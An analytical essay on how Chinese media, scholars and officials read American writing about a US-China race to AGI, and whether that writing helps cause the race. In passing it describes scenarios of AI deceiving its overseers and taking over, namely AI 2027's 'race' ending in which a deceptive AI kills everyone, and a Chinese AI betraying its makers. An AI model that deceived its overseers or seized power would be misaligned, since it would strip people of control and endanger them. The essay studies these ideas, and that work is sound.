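# How Chinese analysts read American writing about a race to AGI, and whether that writing helps to cause the race

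## The American texts and their Chinese readers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks. Since 2024, American entrepreneurs, forecasters and officials have published a series of texts that describe AI development as a contest with China, and several of them describe AGI as the prize. Their potential readers in China include journalists, scholars, military officers and officials. One worry is that the writing is self-fulfilling, because a government that reads that its rival intends to reach AGI first and dominate with it may start racing when it otherwise would not have. How justified that worry is depends partly on what the texts say, how much authority each one has, and which Chinese readers can pass them to their superiors.

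The term AGI is ambiguous in both English and Chinese. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every mental task. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean something weaker, "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. A Chinese plan to develop it may therefore aim to match the human mind or only to build better office software.

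In the race narrative, the United States and China compete to reach AGI first, and the winner gains a lasting advantage. The narrative relies heavily on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Coming second in AI might otherwise mean losing some profit and prestige, but a rival with a decisive advantage could keep a country in second place permanently. Many of the American writers argue that a small lead could become decisive through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster, so that a lead of a few months grows too large for any rival to close.

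### Private essays and scenarios

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. It argues that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, opens with the military stakes. Aschenbrenner compares the advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could make a war just as lopsided, and a lead of months might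 be enough. He also suggests that the leader could find and disable the nuclear weapons of a rival such as China before the rival could use them, which would put the rival's survival at risk.

The chapter is more conditional about China than its title suggests. Aschenbrenner writes of what will follow "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and admits that he does not know the Party's intentions. In mid-2024 he judged Chinese models to be, at best, level with those of second-tier American labs. He saw two ways for China to catch up. It could outbuild the United States, since its domestic chips were good enough and it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total. Its spies could also steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), because security at American labs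 was so poor.

Aschenbrenner wants Washington to lock down the labs, keep the largest computing clusters on American soil and have the companies work with the military and intelligence agencies. In a later chapter he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, because either side could break out of it too easily. He instead wants America to have a lead of perhaps two years, so that it could spend some of that time making the technology safe. Washington would offer Beijing a deal only once an American victory was certain. It would promise noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if Beijing accepted rules against the spread of the technology.

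*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, accepts much the same stakes but reaches a different conclusion. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that Beijing would see it as a bid for domination and would sabotage it or escalate. They instead propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would know that its rivals can and will disable any project that comes close to unilateral dominance, at first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by strikes on data centres. They also urge Washington to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and rogue states, and to make more chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan.

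*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it as a month-by-month story with Thomas Larsen and other colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent, a stand-in for firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. In the section "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind and China holds about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Party's General Secretary has so far distrusted software companies. Hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race already under way, so he begins to nationalise AI research and gather chips at a single guarded site beside a nuclear power plant.

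In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027, in an operation that takes under two hours. The American president responds with cyberattacks, and both sides move forces around Taiwan. By August the Chinese leadership, afraid of losing, sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the United States hands more and more power to an AI that is deceiving it and eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, American leaders pause, build a system they can trust, and make a bargain with China's weaker and untrustworthy AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that a race leads both sides to cut corners on safety, and that it ends in war, a deal or the effective surrender of whoever is behind.

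A Chinese reader who knows the scenario only from a summary may get a different order of events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by a co-author, has the American government waking up to AI in early 2027 and China "around the same time". In the full text, China moves more than half a year before the United States.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its authors deny in a footnote that they are trying to bring about what they describe. The AI Futures Project published its recommendations later, in July 2026, as Plan A, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a wish list and a road map. Axios' *First look* (2026), reporting on the proposal, also mentions that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, so a private text can evidently reach the top of the American government without becoming its policy.

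Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. He runs one of the companies in the race, and the essay is not a statement of government policy. According to Semafor, it warns that AI could seize power by itself, that autocratic states could use it for repression, and that individuals could make biological weapons. Amodei wants democracies to outpace autocracies while moving carefully, and he asks for controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and rules requiring AI companies to be more open. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

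### Advice to Congress and government policy

The 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is advice to Congress, although it looks more like an official decision to race for AGI than the other American texts do. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor and report on the security implications of economic relations with China. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, who cannot fund programmes or give orders to government departments. In November 2024 they voted unanimously for the report, which made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and obtain it. The commission suggested authority for the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also suggested a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American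 defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders ahead of all others.

Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that they had left the project's design to the executive branch, and that he imagined contracts with industry on the model of the Apollo programme. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. The commission had found that the United States was ahead in AI models and computing power, but Kuiken argued mainly from caution, saying that Washington should assume China could surprise it at any time.

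The word "race" is just as common in government policy, where it has a broader meaning. The Trump administration released its AI plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes it as a policy for keeping American supremacy over China in AI. The plan itself, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with a statement by Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A foreign reader could easily find Aschenbrenner's argument in that statement.

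The plan describes a different prize, however. Its introduction, quoted in The Hill, says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set world standards and reap economic and military benefits. The race it describes is for customers and standards as much as for the most capable model. The White House's online summary groups the measures under innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. It says the world's most powerful AI systems should be American, but adds that growth and jobs come from the uses of a technology. The summary does not use the term AGI. The measures that affect China most directly would enforce chip export controls more strictly, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

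Four months later Trump signed an executive order that used the commission's favoured comparison. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It orders the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for science from its supercomputers and federal datasets, train scientific models on it, and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, as far as available funds allow. The order mentions neither AGI nor China. An analyst in Beijing who reads it beside the commission's report could still take it for the recommended AGI project under another name, because both documents use the Manhattan Project comparison and the order came a year after the report.

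### The Chinese readers

In China, the people who can write most freely about American texts tend to be the furthest from decision-making. The published record therefore contains more of their views than those of people with more influence, and any estimate of what "China" thinks of the race narrative has to allow for this.

Technology media are usually the first to cover a new American text. These are commercial sites and accounts on the messaging service WeChat, such as Jiqizhixin (机器之心) and QbitAI (量子位), that translate or summarise foreign AI news for engineers, investors and students. They have no formal role in policy. They have wide latitude to write about models and test scores, but very little to write about Taiwan or the Party leadership. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a qualitative analysis, notes that the state sets limits on all mainstream outlets,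 and that a cut might come from a cautious writer, an editor, a publisher's guidelines or an instruction from the authorities. Outsiders can rarely tell which.

University institutes are somewhat closer to the government. The best known abroad is the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Its researchers meet American counterparts in unofficial dialogues on AI and security. Scholars at such institutes read English, sign their own articles and can disagree publicly about what Washington intends, though they do not attack the Party's line. Ministries may ask them for advice. Some, like Fu, have also worked in government, and those personal ties probably matter more than the institute's formal position.

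Some university researchers and state-backed laboratories read the American texts as participants in the race. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) was founded in 2020 and is backed by Beijing's city government and the national science ministry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. A laboratory that depends on public money for AGI has a reason to tell officials that the Americans are serious about it, much as an American company has a reason to talk about China.

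Other institutes belong to the state outright. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) answers to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The China Institute of International Studies answers to the foreign ministry, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology to the ministry for industry. Their analysts publish articles and also write internal reports for officials that outsiders do not see. They can reach decision-makers much more directly than professors can, but they have much less room to depart from the official view. An article they publish may show either what the ministry believes or what it would like foreigners to think it believes.

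The military has its own readers. The Academy of Military Sciences does research for the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The National Defense University trains senior officers, and the National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and develops military technology. Officers at these institutions publish under their own names in journals and in the military's newspaper. They may speculate quite boldly about future wars as long as they stay within the Party's general line. Their articles are not orders or doctrine, and like *AI 2027* they do not represent government policy.

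Officials are closest to decisions but say the least in public. The Politburo study session is one of the few visible channels between them and outside experts. At these regular meetings of about two hours, the Party's top leaders take up a subject that the General Secretary considers a priority. The analyst Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that experts use the sessions to inform the leaders, and Xi Jinping uses them to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The Politburo held sessions on AI in 2018 and on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, led the 2025 session. ChinaTalk counts Xi's remarks at the end of it among his very few direct statements on AI. The official news agency Xinhua published an account of the remarks, which Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* provides in English.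 The lecture remains unpublished, so it is unclear what American writing, if any, informed it.

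## How a forecast of a race could help to cause one

The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound American bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its debts, so depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms others. The bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the false idea true. Predictions about nature do not have this effect. For example, a forecast of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

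Another of Merton's examples, closer to the case of AGI, is of two nations that come to believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles of arms grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce one. Merton added that the prophet will then cite events as proof that he was right from the start. If Beijing launched a crash AGI programme in 2027, the programme alone would not show whether Aschenbrenner had merely foreseen it, as his admirers would say, or had helped to cause it, as his critics would.

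### Correct forecasts, spirals and mirror-imaging

Whether a forecast was self-fulfilling or merely correct depends on what would have happened if people had believed something else. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, applies this test to a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted. If the pupil does well, the belief was self-fulfilling only if the pupil would have done worse had the teacher thought less of them. Otherwise the teacher just judged correctly. For AGI, the test is whether Beijing would act differently if Americans had written about AI as an ordinary commercial technology.

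Biggs also gives a reason to be careful with Merton's parable. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. A run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed sound banks. A bank's finances may therefore matter more to its survival than a rumour, even a widely believed one.

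A security dilemma can arise without a false prediction. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea in the 1970s, described how a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour arms too. He argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, since the same data centre could be used to design medicines or run cyberattacks. Jervis also described a spiral of mistrust, in which each government knows that its own intentions are peaceful, assumes that its rival knows this too, and therefore interprets the rival's arming as hostility.

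A spiral can begin with a prophecy, as it does for Merton's two nations, or with a missile or an export ban that no essayist had predicted. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace the AI version to the technology. They argue that the mere possibility that the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world may set off a security dilemma and an arms race. (The Chinese scholar Qi Haotian objects to the phrase "security dilemma".) Better essays might prevent a spiral that essays would otherwise start, but they would have little effect on one started by data centres and chip bans.

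Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that a rival thinks as one does, and the assumption can stay wrong indefinitely. The political commentator Richard Hanania gives the example of supporters of genetic enhancement, some of whom argued that China, without Christian or progressive scruples, would soon produce "super babies" and dominate the world. Beijing instead imprisoned He Jiankui, the first scientist to create a gene-edited baby, for three years, and in practice it treats surrogacy as a crime. The forecast was wrong, and making it did not push China toward genetic enhancement. People who worry about the race narrative can make the same mistake if they assume that a Chinese official would find *Situational Awareness* as alarming as they do.

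### Who makes the argument

The worry that talk of a race could help to cause one is several years older than the texts of 2024. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration instead. They acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China announcing ambitious goals for global leadership in AI.

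Hanania applied the worry to *Situational Awareness*. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel had asked Aschenbrenner whether the manuscript might make China focus on AI. Aschenbrenner accepted that the trade-off was difficult and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania thought they would, but that it would not help. "The danger isn't that Xi Jinping reads Leopold", he wrote, but that American policymakers would come to assume that AI is mainly a matter of national security, and that Chinese officials would then pick up the assumption from them.

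This argument rests on Hanania's view that officials often copy their peers instead of working out which policy would make their country strongest, and that ideas flow from West to East much more often than the other way. His examples are communism, the foreign advice behind China's economic opening, and the one-child policy, which he traces to Western alarm about population growth. Those ideas took years or decades to shape Chinese policy, so they are better evidence for his general view than for the claim that a manuscript published in 2024 could do so by 2027, Aschenbrenner's earliest date for AGI.

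*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), an essay for Palladium Magazine, puts more of the blame on companies. Werner argues that AI labs and their investors switched from talking about benefiting humanity to talking about beating China because it won them government support and helped them fend off regulation. This talk was aimed at Washington, but Chinese leaders could hear it too. If they accepted that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, Werner reasons, they would try either to catch up or to stop AI development altogether, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. American companies could then cite China's efforts as a reason to go faster.

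Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), later a chapter in a 2026 book. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The fiction is dangerous because it could bring about the race it describes. His claim that the story is false also matters to the argument, because a prophecy is self-fulfilling in Merton's sense only if it is false at the start. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a slightly more guarded passage, which says that the narrative of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

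Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, that the country's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Academics have taken up the argument too. In a 2025 review of the literature on an "AI cold war", Yujia He and Heeks report that critics blame the phrase for "self-reinforced militarisation", among other things. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that it "may feel compelled to do so" if the race narrative takes hold. They cite Werner's essay, in which she reasons about how Chinese leaders would logically respond. Neither she nor Hanania identifies a Chinese decision that resulted from reading an American text.

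### The five premises and the case against each

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Chinese decision-makers encounter the American texts, either directly or in summary.
2. They take the texts as evidence of what the United States intends, or of how much is at stake in AGI.
3. They feel more threatened as a result.
4. They change Chinese policy because of it.
5. The change makes the race real.

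The argument depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about a third.

Decision-makers in Beijing may never read the texts. *Situational Awareness* is long and in English, and a summary can leave out whatever would have alarmed them. Hanania answers that they do not need to read it, because the ideas can reach them through American policy. This keeps his conclusion but changes the argument, since Beijing would then be responding to what Washington did. In a similar process that Biggs calls reactive conflict, police who expect a crowd to be violent attack it, and the crowd fights back without having to know what the police believed. If a race starts this way, American essays matter only to the extent that they changed American policy.

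Even a Chinese official who reads the texts closely can dismiss them as lobbying. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that American AI companies have used the race to argue for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and the removal of state regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the same message in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. Companies would have reason to talk this way whether or not the US government planned to race, so Beijing can learn little about the government's plans from what they say.

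The texts' claims about the stakes are also easy to dismiss. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction", and a Chinese reader could agree. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself expects policymakers in general to treat superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. An official document such as the 2024 commission report is harder to dismiss, at least for a reader who does not know how little power the commission has.

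The texts also probably do not make Beijing feel much more threatened than it already did. A government that believes Washington wants to hold it back learns little from an essay urging Washington to do so. An undated Hoover Institution essay, probably written around 2018 because it describes university partnerships announced that year as new, already called the US-China security dilemma severe and seemingly worsening. Washington went on to impose or tighten tariffs and chip controls well before Aschenbrenner published anything.

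China's nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that the texts would frighten it much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep key systems off networks. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what the technology can really do. Fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack first even if such a strike is impossible, so Fearon's argument would reassure China's leaders only if they believed it.

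The fourth premise, that China changes its policy because of the texts, is the hardest to prove, because nearly any Chinese AI policy has other possible motives. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a government that wants AI adoption to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Werner presents China's limits on gallium and germanium exports, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024, as responses to American restrictions. The fund came a month before *Situational Awareness* appeared, and China had good reason to pay for its own chips as it lost access to foreign ones, whatever it thought about AGI.

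The objection to the last premise is that a frightened government has options besides racing. Beijing could concentrate on diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy, which would be ordinary economic policy. It could propose a treaty. It could also sabotage American projects or move against Taiwan, either of which could be worse than a race. There may also already be a race without China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. If so, Beijing's entry would make the race more dangerous but would not create it.

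Some writers doubt that there is a prize to race for. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare (2026) that AI competition has no finish line, and that knowledge about AI leaks and rivals copy it quickly. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet, in *ai as a trojan horse race*, distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and going fast being the best selfish strategy for each of them. The word "race" suggests both. Two frightened governments could easily build AI very fast even if that were not the best selfish strategy for either. This would still be dangerous, but contrary to the race narrative, each side could do better for itself by slowing down.

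### The reply that rivalry is enough

A reader who thinks that states always compete for power can reject the whole argument. On this view, American authors are only describing a race that will happen whatever anyone writes, because China and the United States are rivals, neither can be sure of the other's intentions, and AGI might give one of them dominance. Hanania recalls a class in which the political scientist John Mearsheimer, applying a theory about great powers, said that he sometimes told Chinese audiences that conflict with the United States was practically inevitable. Hanania thought this an ideal example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because war becomes more likely if both sides believe the theory.

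Aschenbrenner's version of the reply relies more on technology. Hanania quotes his prediction that the Chinese Communist Party will take note as software engineering starts to be automated, AI revenue surges and companies build trillion-dollar computing clusters. Aschenbrenner expects the same events to alert the American government. If he is right, his manuscript could at most have given Beijing a little advance notice of what it was about to see for itself.

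This is a serious objection, but rivalry alone does not explain the timing. The two countries were already rivals in 2025, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no Chinese race to AGI, and in October 2026, when Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign of one. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the American government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would probably not have done that if it were sure AGI would decide who dominates the world.

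Aschenbrenner could reply that neither government has seen enough yet. Rivalry may make a race likely in the long run, while writing affects when it begins. That would be a smaller effect than the one Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, but if American texts brought a race forward by two years, the world would have two fewer years to work on safety or negotiate limits.

### A worked example

Biggs explains why people sometimes act on a belief before they have good evidence for it. A depositor who withdraws money from a sound bank loses very little, but one who leaves it in a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for more information makes that loss more likely. A government that fears being left behind in AI could reason the same way.

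The numbers here are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose that Beijing and Washington must each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back, and that Beijing values the four outcomes as follows:

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Beijing races | 3 | 2 |

Beijing's best outcome is mutual restraint, with a payoff of 4, and its worst is holding back while the United States races, with a payoff of 0. Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States races. The average payoff is 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p* from racing and 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p* from holding back. Racing is therefore better when *p* is above 1/3.

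Suppose Beijing initially puts the probability of an American race at *p* = 0.2. Holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. Then an American text appears that is three times as likely to exist if the United States is racing as if it is not. The odds of an American race rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which makes *p* 3/7, or about 0.43. Racing is now worth about 2.6 and holding back about 2.3, so Beijing races.

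Although Beijing's calculation is correct, there is still a 4/7 chance that the United States was holding back. In that case, Beijing has started the race. If Washington has the same payoffs and sees the Chinese programme, it will race too, making the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

A weaker text, only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the United States is racing as if it is not, raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.23, and Beijing still holds back. To change the decision, a text must be more than twice as likely to appear if the United States is racing. An essay by an investor or an AI company probably falls short, since either would have reason to write it whether or not the United States was racing. A large AGI programme funded by Congress would be much stronger evidence, though it would be an American action and not just a piece of writing.

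Now suppose that Beijing learns nothing new about American intentions from the text but concludes from it that being left behind would be a disaster, worth −6 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4 − 10*p*, and racing is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Beijing's original estimate of 0.2 is higher than that, so it would race. With that estimate, it would race if being left behind were worth anything less than −2.

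What Chinese leaders believe about the stakes can therefore matter more than what they believe about American intent. Aschenbrenner's chapter on China could affect both beliefs. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against an American race, but its account of the stakes could frighten Beijing too. A text with no hostile remarks about China could still make a race more likely if it persuaded Chinese leaders that coming second would be ruinous. It could also make a race less likely if it persuaded them that a race would end with nobody in control of the AI.

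With some payoffs, evidence about American intentions would not change Beijing's decision. If Beijing values dominance more than mutual restraint, racing alone might be worth 5 to it, instead of the 3 in the original table. Racing would then give it 5 instead of 4 if the United States holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the United States races, so Beijing will race whatever it believes about Washington. People who think rivalry is enough to cause a race have this case in mind. If Beijing instead thinks that AGI is a fantasy, so that being left behind is worth 2.5 and the other payoffs are as in the original table, it will hold back whatever Washington does. A text about American intentions can change a government's decision only if that government would race when it expected the United States to race and would otherwise prefer not to.

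## What reaches Chinese readers, and what is left out

Outsiders do not know what Chinese decision-makers read, so it is hard to check whether the American texts reach them. Two studies looked instead at Chinese media, where anyone can compare an article with the original. Both found that coverage was quick and often respectful, but that much of it left out the parts about China.

### The first days of *AI 2027* in Chinese

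*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, posted on the forum LessWrong, focuses on 4 to 7 April 2025, the first days after the scenario's release. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an AI research tool to look for more. They analysed nine items: one news article, one forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

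The news article, by the WeChat technology account AI Era (新智元), appeared within a day of the scenario and then ran on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet. Its headline said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and reduce people to "NPCs", the background characters of a video game. None of the eight entries in the article's timeline mentions China. It leaves out both the nationalisation of Chinese AI research and the theft of the American model. The article does include critics of the scenario and Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity.

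Other writers made similar cuts. On Tencent News, the blogger Liu Pangpang kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, joked that it had woken ahead of schedule, and dropped the rest of the rivalry. A user of the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. The clip ended before the part about a race with China. A small blog called Yumiok left China out altogether. It also repeated AI Era's mistake of describing the 71-page scenario as 76 pages long, so its author probably copied from AI Era or from someone who had. When writers copy each other, one person's cut can spread to several sites and look like a coordinated policy.

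The Chinese side of the story appeared mostly where few people would see it. A post on the developer site Juejin, titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", covered the stolen model, Taiwan and both endings. The LessWrong study suggests that the "science fiction" label allowed the post's author to discuss sensitive subjects. The post had 24 views by 18 April. The blogger Liu Wei described the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, but called China "East Big" (东大). He may live abroad, since he used WordPress, which is hard to run from inside China.

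A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, was the large exception, with 155,480 views and at least 36 answers. Contributors argued openly about chip controls and the rivalry with the United States. Many complained the scenario was biased against China. One said 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants and asked why its former employees hated China. Some thought Beijing should take Taiwan or be tougher on Washington. Others dismissed the scenario as "semi-science fiction" and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. At least one took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had been good.

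The thread shows that an American text can anger Chinese readers without persuading them that AGI is near. But its contributors chose to post on a public forum, and nothing suggests that any of them advises the government. Nine items from a few days are too few to support percentages, and most of them, apart from the thread, had very small audiences.

### Four essays and 61 sources

In May 2026, AI Frontiers published a larger study, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, for which a researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four of the American texts. The study's readership figures are rough estimates for all the coverage of each text.

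| Text | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | hundreds of thousands | not given separately |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | hundreds of thousands | not given separately |
| *AI 2027* | over 20 | over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | over 20 | over 1 million | 18% |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. If the estimates come from adding up views, they count a person who opened three articles as three readers, and they include people who closed the page after a paragraph. A million is still a large audience for writing of this kind, though a tiny part of a population of 1.4 billion. The first study found much less interest in *AI 2027*, probably because it stopped counting so early.

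According to AI Frontiers, 85% of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position on what the essays said. Some wrote warmly about the essayists. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", despite his support for controls on chip exports to China. But a neutral summary does not show whether its writer or its readers believed the essay. Many of the writers had also left the race out of their summaries, so their neutrality applied only to the rest of the essay.

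Only 43% of the sources, or about 26 of the 61, mentioned competition between the United States and China, and they nearly always did so in passing. Sources on *AI 2027* mentioned it much more often than sources on Amodei's essay because rivalry drives the plot of *AI 2027* and is hard to leave out of a retelling. Amodei covers several kinds of risk, so a summary can skip the one that involves China. If each source covered only one text, about half of the 19 sources on *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* mentioned the competition. The samples are so small that two or three more articles could change any of these rates noticeably.

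The study found very little coverage by state bodies. The Paper ran pieces on *AI 2027* and on Amodei's essay, and a "state-backed think tank" discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. AI Frontiers does not name the think tank, which makes it hard to judge the discussion's importance. A discussion at CICIR, the civilian intelligence service's institute, might well reach decision-makers, while one at a provincial institute might reach nobody in Beijing. The Paper's item on *AI 2027* is weak evidence of official interest, because AI Era wrote it, not The Paper's own staff.

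### A "full translation" without the Party

Some of the cuts were small. AI Frontiers found that a headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and that a summary of Amodei's essay discussed the misuse of AI to seize power only in general terms. The most revealing case is a translation by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a prominent financial news service. According to AI Frontiers, it omitted only the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat.

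In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears "in order of severity" and puts the Chinese Communist Party first. Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test! Anthropic CEO warns* (2026) drops the paragraph on the Party but keeps the phrase about severity, so its list begins with democracies. A reader would conclude that Amodei considers democratic governments the greatest danger. More than that paragraph seems to be missing, although the English version of the article, available on a brokerage's news site, is advertised as a full translation.

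The same chapter is missing its paragraph on AI surveillance, which mentions the Party at the end. The cut is easy to detect because the next page refers to three earlier methods of seizing power, and only two remain. A sentence about TikTok as possible Party propaganda is also missing, as is Amodei's demand that nobody sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Party. Wallstreetcn keeps his attack on the arguments for "this sale", but the text no longer explains which sale he means. Translation back into English may account for some small changes of wording, but it probably doesn't explain the loss of whole paragraphs.

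Whoever edited the chapter removed the Party's name but left most of the rivalry in place. The chapter still puts China several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips and argues against giving its AI industry a boost in the years that matter most. It also describes Taiwan as a democracy to be defended and argues that democracies should outmatch autocracies militarily.

Wallstreetcn also kept the argument about the stakes. If only one country's military had powerful AI, a war against it would be like one between humans and mice, and the leading country might be able to extend its lead until nobody could catch up. A Chinese investor could learn from this version that coming second might be disastrous and that the head of a leading American AI company wants China to come second, neither of which appears in AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027*.

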